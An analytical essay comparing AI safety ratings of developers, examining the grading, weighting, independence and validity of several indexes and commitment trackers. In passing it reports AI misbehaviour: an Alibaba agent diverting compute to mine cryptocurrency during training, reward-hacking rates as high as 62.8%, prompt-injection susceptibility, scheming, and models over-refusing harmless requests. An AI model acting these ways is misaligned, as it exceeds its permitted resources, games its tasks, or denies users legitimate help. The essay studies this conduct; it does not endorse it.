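| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The scores in the last column can't be reproduced from the letter grades, because the institute averaged the domain scores before turning them into letters, and each letter covers a range of scores. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its reported score is 2.66. OpenAI's letters average 2.10, and its reported score is 2.28.

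For all nine companies, the reported overall score is higher than the average of the domain letters, so the institute must have rounded domain scores down to get the letters. A domain score of 2.69 becomes a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. Meta's overall score of 1.32 confirms this, since it could not have been higher than about 1.26 if the institute had rounded each domain to the nearest letter. The institute also rounded down to get the overall letters.

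| Company | Average of the six letters | Reported score | Reported letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
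| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of the institute's headline results depend on rounding scores down to the lower letter grade, which is a normal convention. The institute reported that no company scored above a C+, and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The results table shows its C as a fall from the previous edition, but the text above the table gives it a C+.

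Letter grades lose the most information at the bottom of the scale. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 apart, but D- and F are 0.7 apart, and every domain score below 0.7 becomes an F. A company that gets a D- from two reviewers and an F from a third therefore gets an F for that domain. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. Its overall score is 0.33, so its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. The D- domain contributes less than 1.0 of that, and each F domain less than 0.7. At least two of the F domains must therefore have scored above zero, which means that at least one reviewer gave Mistral a grade better than an F in each of them.

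Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the closest pair. Their letter grades are identical in five domains, and in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- where Z.ai has an F. The letter grades would therefore put Alibaba Cloud fifth, but the reported scores put Z.ai fifth, by 0.88 to 0.87. Even in a domain graded by all seven reviewers, one reviewer changing an F to a D- would move a company's overall score by almost 0.02, more than the published gap. The misplaced survey answer could easily have a larger effect than that, so the gap is too small to rank one company above the other.

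### Which ranks survive a different weighting

Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, but the institute gave each domain a sixth of the total. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten. If reviewers treated the indicators in a domain equally, each one under existential safety would count 2.5 times as much as each one under information sharing. Readers who worry mostly about extinction may still think a sixth is too little for existential safety, while those who worry about children using chatbots may want current harms to count for more.

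The published figures allow a rough test of this. Multiplying Meta's overall score by six gives the sum of its domain scores, 7.92. Its D- for current harms stands for a score between 0.7 and 1.0. Counting that domain twice means adding it once more and dividing by seven, which gives Meta between 1.23 and 1.27. The same calculation gives Z.ai between 1.00 and 1.04, so Meta stays fourth. Doubling the weight of any one of the six domains leaves every rank unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may swap places, and almost certainly would if governance counted double.

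A more extreme weighting, with current harms making up half the total, would move Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta. Both would score at least 1.20, and Meta would score less than that. The institute weighs the domains equally, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep the first three places, in that order, even if any one domain got half the weight.

Nobody outside can run the same test within a domain, because the indicators have no separate grades. The weights reviewers gave them still matter. Alibaba Cloud did better than Google DeepMind on all four collections of safety benchmarks, although it has no result for one test in one collection, yet it got a C- for current harms and Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers may have given more weight to Google's watermarking, which the institute praises, or to an incident in which an Alibaba agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency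 during training. A panel that cared mainly about benchmarks could have graded Alibaba Cloud higher than Google DeepMind. Discretion lets experts discount tests they think are poor, but the institute acknowledges that it makes grades somewhat less consistent.

### Confidential grades and unverified claims

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed. A company would get a C+ if three reviewers each gave it a C+ (an average of 2.3), but also if they gave it an A-, a C+ and a D (an average of 2.33). In the second case, the grade depends heavily on who was on the panel. The reviewers did sometimes disagree. When they assessed the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

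Keeping individual grades confidential is reasonable, since academics may grade more frankly if a company they work with cannot look up what they gave it. The institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names. Because the panel is so small, someone might occasionally guess who gave the lowest grade, but that risk seems worth taking to let readers see where the experts agree.

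A second weakness is that the institute has to take companies at their word. On the indicator for the Seoul commitments, the index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. For Anthropic, at least, the source is the company's own survey answer, so it may be further along or may have judged itself more generously.

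The institute publishes the survey responses in full, which is a partial safeguard against false answers because a company's own staff can see and contradict them. In the current harms category, much of the evidence comes from outside benchmarks, lawsuits and journalists. Anthropic also came first in that category, so its lead does not rest only on what it says about itself. Much of the evidence on internal safeguards cannot be checked against outside sources in this way.

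### Whether the Index measures agreement with its authors

Two of the ten indicators under information sharing concern the Future of Life Institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the Index's survey, and the other whether the company or its leaders endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 open letter that the institute describes as its own. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This indicator would count against a company that takes safety seriously but thinks such a ban is unwise.

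If reviewers weighed all ten indicators equally, a company that went from zero to an A on both the survey and the statement would gain only 0.8 in the domain and 0.13 overall. That would not change the order of the top four, but it could decide fifth place, because Z.ai returned the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Reviewers were free to ignore both indicators, and some may have. Counting the survey is defensible, since answering it gives the public information it would not otherwise have. Counting the statement is harder to justify. The institute argues that endorsing it is a public commitment to restraint, but an endorsement mainly shows which policy the company favours, and the institute could report that without grading it.

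Critics can make a similar complaint about the panel. Revanur leads an advocacy group and Krueger founded another, Evitable. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's page for the Index. The institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest, but reviewers can hold strong views without a financial stake.

Strict reviewers would probably lower every company's grade without changing the order much, provided they are equally strict with all of them, so the ranking deserves more trust than the letter grades. A reviewer's general outlook is likely to matter most in the existential safety domain, where no company got more than a D+. A reviewer who thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence is unlikely to give any company's plan for doing so a good grade. That judgement may well be right, but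 a more optimistic panel might have given several companies a C. The institute could test this by inviting a few reviewers who are sceptical of catastrophic risk and publishing their average grades separately.

### Open models and Chinese law

After coming last, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. His reply explains some gaps in the evidence but doesn't address Mistral's objection.

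Some indicators fit open models badly. One covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. The indicators on watermarks and on instructions to models also make most sense when the developer runs the service itself. But another indicator favours open models by crediting companies whose users can run a model privately. A safety index also has good reason to count whether anyone can remove a model's safeguards, because that affects the model's safety.

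Mistral's open release of its models explains little of its result. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release their most advanced models for download, and both scored higher. Z.ai scored highest, at 0.94, among the eight companies with scores on AIR-Bench, a Stanford-hosted test of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. Mistral scored lowest, at 0.40. It also had no safety framework, which a company can write whether its models are open or closed.

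The Index mostly rewards published voluntary policies, which creates a difficulty for the three Chinese companies. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. Chinese rules require security assessments before some services launch, and penalties can reach 5% of turnover. A company could do a lot of safety work for its regulator without publishing it.

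The institute tried to correct for this by including a summary of Chinese law in each grading sheet. In places it went further and used the law as evidence of what companies do. Under watermarking, all three Chinese companies get a "Yes" because a national standard requires labels on AI-generated content, whereas the entries for American companies describe what each company does. The institute says that the ratings of Chinese companies without a safety framework largely reflect their regulatory environment. The correction probably raised their grades, at least in some domains. It could do little to help them in risk assessment because, according to the summary, China has no binding national rules on the dangers of the most advanced models. All three failed that domain. If they do test for such dangers, they could improve their grades by publishing the results.

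## Other ratings of developers and why they disagree

Several other ratings cover the same ground as the AI Safety Index, but they rank the developers differently. Meta scores about a quarter as high as Google DeepMind in one and slightly higher in another. The rankings differ mostly because the raters assess different things: a company's actions, the text of its safety framework, how much it discloses, or how its models respond to harmful requests.

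### Actions, judged by one person

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, rates companies on what they do about extreme risks. In 2025 he replaced his original list with a new scorecard. In the version of 13 July 2025, each of seven companies has a percentage score in each of seven categories, and its overall score is a weighted average of these (AI Lab Watch, 2025). Stein-Perlman based the weights on how much he thought each category mattered for safety at the time and how much its criteria could reveal.

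| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
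| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Scheming is when a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. Microsoft scored 3% and DeepSeek 1%. About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points come from risk assessment and safety research, and nearly four of Meta's five come from safety research alone.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the 2025 version, that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought them much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question because Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. He ran the site alone and, at its launch, without funding. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect anything companies have done since.

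The 2024 launch had already started an argument about what such a scorecard should count. A commenter from the Center for AI Safety objected that the deployment category penalised companies for publishing model weights, which they thought was not clearly harmful. Meta had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing costs against benefits. Another reader first disagreed with the objection, then checked and agreed. The first criterion let a lab publish weights if it had a good policy for assessing the risk, but the remaining criteria required specific countermeasures anyway. Stein-Perlman admitted that parts of the site contradicted his own principle. Mistral's later complaint about the AI Safety Index raised the same problem. Publishing a weak model's weights may do no harm, but publishing those of a very capable model can't be undone.

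The same commenter wanted companies to be scored on how they respond to legislation. The Center had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. The commenter thought this might distinguish companies better than most of the existing criteria. Stein-Perlman replied that he would link to a good account of companies' policy advocacy if one existed, and perhaps defer to it. None of the seven categories in his 2025 scorecard covers lobbying, but the AI Safety Index has an indicator for it. A scorecard is easier to fill in without lobbying, but a company can then earn credit for a safety measure while lobbying against a law that would require it.

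### Written policies

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scores the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible for this work.

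One criterion is whether the framework states a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company is willing to accept. A company could state this as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Scorers rated each framework at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

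Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision on every criterion would get 51%, so almost half the scale is for things that no company has put in writing. The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before a later version dropped the unilateral pause commitment.

SaferAI's scorers read only the companies' frameworks. They ignored system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them. The score is therefore easy to misread as a measure of what companies have put into practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained 100% as meaning that a company had implemented measures in an exemplary way, and SaferAI's own scale also uses the word "implementation".

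### Disclosure

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their practices and main models. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. One indicator covers whether a company discloses the name of its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic named its crawler and explained how it treats opt-outs. Anthropic got no point on the next indicator, about training on user data.

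*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the index's third edition. It came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

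The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly for the capability of their models, and IBM is not among them. IBM's top score on the transparency index does not mean that it is the safest AI developer. It might even be easier to be open about a model that few people fear.

### Model behaviour

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 that rates models rather than companies. It covered 56 models at launch. The index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five evaluations. Four are public, and the company built the fifth to test whether common tricks get past a model's refusals. Each model gets a refusal rate for harmful requests and a compliance rate for harmless requests of the same type. Its score is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on refusals.

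If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. Even when a score also penalizes over-refusal, the order can depend on how much weight it gives to refusing harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the public evaluations, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average risk of 14 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 22. OpenAI's o1 had a risk of 22 and an over-refusal score of 5. Subtracting each figure from 100 and averaging the two results puts o1 ahead, by about 87 to 82. Claude moves ahead once the harmful requests get more than about 69% of the weight. Both models are old, but a buyer choosing between current ones faces the same trade-off.

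Artificial Analysis limited its tests to harms that nearly everybody condemns, and left out those where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open models on its own machines without extra safety filters. Leaving out the filters is a sensible way to imitate a determined attacker, who would remove them, but an open model may score worse than it would inside a carefully run product.

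A single score for behaviour can hide large differences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker of 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reward hacked, or exploited loopholes instead of doing the task, at a rate of 62.8%. Google's safety results therefore depend partly on which model is tested.

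### The same developers side by side

Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates represent model behaviour in the last column below, where lower is better. The others are ratings of companies.

| Developer | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Reward hacking, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% | 4th of 13 | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) |
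| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | 7th | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | 5th | C (2.01) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | 9th | D+ (1.32) | – |
| xAI | 3% | 16% | Joint 12th | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

In all four company ratings, Anthropic ranks first among these five companies and xAI ranks last. The order of the other three depends on what the rater measured.

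The ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta show the disagreement most clearly. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind a lot of credit for safety research and for testing its models, and gave Meta almost none for testing. SaferAI's ratings don't count either activity. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta's framework with explaining how particular catastrophes could come about and with more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. They mark Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in 2025 that Google scored low despite doing some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. For these two companies, AI Lab Watch is probably the better guide to which does more about safety, while SaferAI is the one to consult on which has promised something it could later break.

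xAI's 16% from SaferAI and 3% from AI Lab Watch differ for a similar reason. The company wrote a framework, and SaferAI scored it at face value. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

Two ratings of openness also disagree about xAI. AI Lab Watch gave it 28% for sharing information on risks, compared with 13% for Google DeepMind, while the transparency index ranks xAI joint last and Google fifth. Stein-Perlman was looking for information about incidents, risks and dangerous capabilities. The transparency index also covers training data, energy use, labour and economic impact, and a company can disclose a lot about these without revealing whether its model is dangerous. The two raters sometimes want opposite things. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency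 Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should keep some of their capabilities research to themselves, so a lab that did this for safety reasons could lose points for transparency.

The AI Safety Index combines policies, disclosure, test results and conduct, and leaves experts to weigh them, which is why its ranking looks like a compromise between the other ratings. But it differs from AI Lab Watch on which developer assesses risk best. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied outside testers, whereas Stein-Perlman scored Anthropic well ahead, by 44% to 32%. The experts may have valued different things, or OpenAI may have improved in the eleven months between the two ratings.

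### Whether someone else would get the same score

A rating is reliable if different people, given the same evidence, reach roughly the same score. AI Lab Watch gives the least assurance of this because one person made the judgements. The transparency index gives more, since each indicator has written notes on what earns the point and companies can dispute their scores. SaferAI published its reasons, with quotations, for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone can repeat the scoring. Its researchers also reviewed each other's scores until little disagreement remained. That probably improved the scores, but readers can't tell from the final numbers how far apart the researchers were at first.

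Small gaps in overall score therefore mean little. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company from 25% to 50% on three of them would add more than one point to its overall score, enough to close the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two marks isn't always sharp. Meta and Google DeepMind tie on the first three dimensions taken together, and Meta's one-point lead comes entirely from governance, where both score poorly (15% against 11%). Governance also keeps Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%.

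Changes in method also complicate comparisons between editions. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, while its 2025 ratings counted only frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025, and the new rule may explain part of the drop. The transparency index changed its indicators between its second and third editions and made several stricter.

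Its scores also depend on how much effort companies put into answering. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to do so in 2025, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers themselves had to compile the reports for Anthropic and five other companies, using an AI agent to help find information they might have missed.

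Automated tests are easier to repeat. OR-Bench, on which one of Artificial Analysis' five evaluations is based, contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound sensitive. The version released by Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* uses a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, so the same answer always gets the same mark. That mark can be wrong, for instance if a model apologises and then helps anyway.

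### Independence and shared evidence

Few raters are completely separate from the companies they rate. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then placed it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Even if the scoring is fair, a company is likely to do well when its raters helped write its framework. Kevin Klyman, a leading contributor to the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work, which seems an adequate precaution.

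Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations. Several of these companies develop models themselves. Artificial Analysis says the harms it tests for first are those its industry partners identified as most concerning. Companies know which harms worry their customers, but they also have a stake in which harms are included.

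Such ties don't always lead to lenient results. Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with NVIDIA, but its tracker showed an NVIDIA model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

The raters also depend on each other. The AI Safety Index takes its four headings on frameworks from SaferAI and some of its evidence on research from AI Lab Watch. Among the five developers compared above, the Index's grades for frameworks put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, as SaferAI's ratings do. This match is not independent confirmation, because reviewers who look at similar documents under the same four headings will tend to agree, and they will all miss anything important that the headings omit. Old evidence can also spread from one rater to another. If Stein-Perlman stopped tracking research when he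 stopped maintaining his site, that part of the Index's evidence was at least eight months old by the time its staff finished collecting in June 2026.

Agreement between raters is more informative when they use different evidence. SaferAI rates companies by reading their policies, while Gray Swan tests for reward hacking by running models. Anthropic and OpenAI lead SaferAI's ratings, and their models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's tests. This modestly supports the view that the two companies' lead is real, but it isn't proof, since companies with more money may simply do better at both.

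### Whether a higher score means less risk

Most readers use these ratings to judge how likely a company is to cause serious harm, so a rating is valid if it measures that. None of these ratings comes with evidence that companies with higher scores cause less harm, and such evidence would be hard to get. Severe accidents are rare, the companies with the most capable models have the most opportunity to cause them, and a company that is open about its incidents will appear to have more. Anthropic, which is ahead of the other four developers in every company rating above, said in November 2026 that it had tightened its test environments after incidents of its own, so counting incidents would make it look worse than a company that never looked for any.

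Raters also tend to measure what they can see. Critics of the first AI Lab Watch scorecard thought Google should have scored above OpenAI and Anthropic on security, not below them, because it has protected valuable data for much longer than either company has existed. Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google's security was better but knew of no objective criterion based on public information that would capture it.

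Tests of models come closer to measuring what worries people, but they can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a post in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates alone give an incomplete picture. A model that refuses every conversation about suicide would score well on such a test but fail someone in a crisis. Anthropic also pointed out that people usually extract dangerous information gradually, so a model that handles the first message safely may fail by the fifth. Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders score its models, but both points seem right. Artificial Analysis partly addresses the first by penalising refusals of harmless requests. Tests of public models also can't show what a developer does with unreleased ones.

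The most common objection to ratings of companies is that they reward paperwork. Writing a good policy costs much less than protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service, and SaferAI gives points only for the written policy. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little, and underrate one that works carefully but publishes little. They also check whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a danger threshold that is far too high. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in December 2025, saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

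Outsiders can't check anything until a company has disclosed it. They could identify xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as a broken promise only because xAI had put the promise in writing. Under California's transparency law, a large developer can also be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A vague policy is therefore safer for the company, and SaferAI usefully works against that incentive by marking down vague wording.

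This reply works for disclosures that someone can use to test a claim about safety. It is much weaker for other disclosures, because a company with a limited budget may sensibly prefer fixing a safeguard to documenting its training data. It also doesn't justify giving full marks for a promise. SaferAI already rewards outside audits on some criteria, and raters could go further by capping the score for any commitment until an outsider has checked that the company kept it.

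## How developers' promises are recorded and checked

A commitment tracker measures a company against its own promises, so the company can't dismiss a bad grade by saying that it never agreed to the standard, as it could with a standard set by others. But the result depends heavily on how the company worded the promise.

At first, hardly anyone checked developers' promises. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks. The forum post *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit* welcomed the news but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

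A thorough check has five steps. The checker saves the exact text of the promise, with its date and signatories, and splits it into parts that are each true or false of a company. The checker then decides what evidence would show whether each part is true, ideally before looking at any company, and scores the companies. Someone then has to keep rechecking the companies' documents, because a company can change a policy at any time.

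### One clause of the Seoul commitments, step by step

In the strictest of the Seoul commitments, at the end of paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds.

Anyone can compare the official text of the commitments with the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, which was collected on 22 September 2024. The list of signatories takes more care, because the UK government added companies to it on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing a framework. People tracking compliance have to decide whether to hold those companies to that deadline.

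Paragraph IV commits a company to at least four things: setting thresholds, having a rule against deploying a model that exceeds them, having a rule against developing such a model, and following both rules. Readers can check the first three from the text of the company's framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that the twenty signatories had published by December 2025, and its counts give a rough score.

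| Part of the promise | Evidence that would settle it | Signatories that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets thresholds | Text of the framework | 9 |
| Says when it would halt deployment | Text of the framework | 9 |
| Says when it would halt development | Text of the framework | 8 |
| Halts when a model exceeds a threshold | Test results, the company's decision and its reasons | Unknown |

The first row may be slightly too low, because METR counted thresholds for capabilities and the Seoul text also allows other kinds.

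Only six companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver had them for deployment only, and Magic and NVIDIA for development only. The natural reading of a promise not to "develop or deploy" is that it rules out both, though a company in either of these last two groups might say it can choose which of the two to halt.

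Even the six passes are not equally strong. In the framework that METR examined, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model with High capability until it had "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and that a model with Critical capability also needed safeguards during development. An outsider could tell whether Meta had stopped, but whether OpenAI had minimised the risks sufficiently would be a matter of judgement. Meta was vaguer about security, promising strict protection for dangerous models only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company can nearly always say that an expensive measure was not commercially practicable.

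The fourth part matters most, but outsiders can rarely score it. It applies only once a model exceeds a threshold, which the developer decides. Paragraph VII of the commitments also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial details. SaferAI's assessment of the twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them.

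The Seoul text complicates the last step, watching for edits. Its opening paragraph allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that the companies publish updates and give their reasons. A company that drops its promise to halt can therefore argue that it has changed its approach and not broken its word. Critics can answer that the halt was the substance of the promise. The text supports both readings, but it clearly requires a published explanation, which a tracker can easily check for.

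### Thirty questions about the White House promises

The most detailed check of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House text contains eight commitments but doesn't say what would fulfil them. Wang and colleagues split it into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt, and wrote criteria for them. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, who deal with abuse of a product. To get the point for this indicator, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both.

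Each indicator is worth one point or zero. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and supplemented their reading with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the criteria helped, but they left a lot to interpretation.

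| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| NVIDIA, Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues give the average as 54% in the abstract of the published version and 53.3% in the results. The individual scores they list average 52.5%. Adobe's score is probably a misprint, since it is out of order in their list and raising it to 50% would bring the average to 53.3%.

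The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because the five companies that scored above zero got at most two points each, which makes ten of a possible 48, or 20.8%.

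Companies scored next lowest on third-party reporting, at 34.4%, with eight scoring zero. This commitment mainly concerns rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 reported what their models could do, though they would presumably have wanted to advertise this anyway.

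The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because joining the Forum was the main way to earn one of the points for sharing information. The seven companies that signed the commitments first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

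The overall score also gives some promises much more weight than others. Public reporting has seven indicators and reporting by third parties has two, so a company gains far more from publishing thorough documents than from paying outsiders to find flaws. Splitting a promise into parts always involves a choice about weights, even if nobody makes it deliberately.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever their search found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without saying so publicly. The researchers may also have missed a document, since companies often remove pages or bury them deep in their websites.

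Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company that disclosed nothing had not necessarily broken its promises. Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they secure model weights, since a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. The eleven zeros therefore do not prove that eleven companies left their models unprotected. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

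Some companies may have scored zero on a promise because it hardly applied to them. Several signatories, for example, mostly don't develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. On the commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio, however, fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they made no image or audio models. A third answer, "does not apply", would have avoided this inconsistency, and a fourth, "not disclosed", would have distinguished companies that disclosed nothing from those known to have failed.

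A point awarded to a company can also mislead, because the evidence comes from the company. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

One way to check on a promise is to ask the company what it has done. In 2024, a year after the first promises, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original signatories, and six answered. Such answers are hard to verify, but they put the company's claims on record, so others can later dispute them.

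Companies can also keep their own record. Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments on a public page beside the actions it says it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies but do not endorse Anthropic's claims. They disagreed with some of the other companies' published accounts. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information, but the researchers thought the promise required more. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who find security flaws but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

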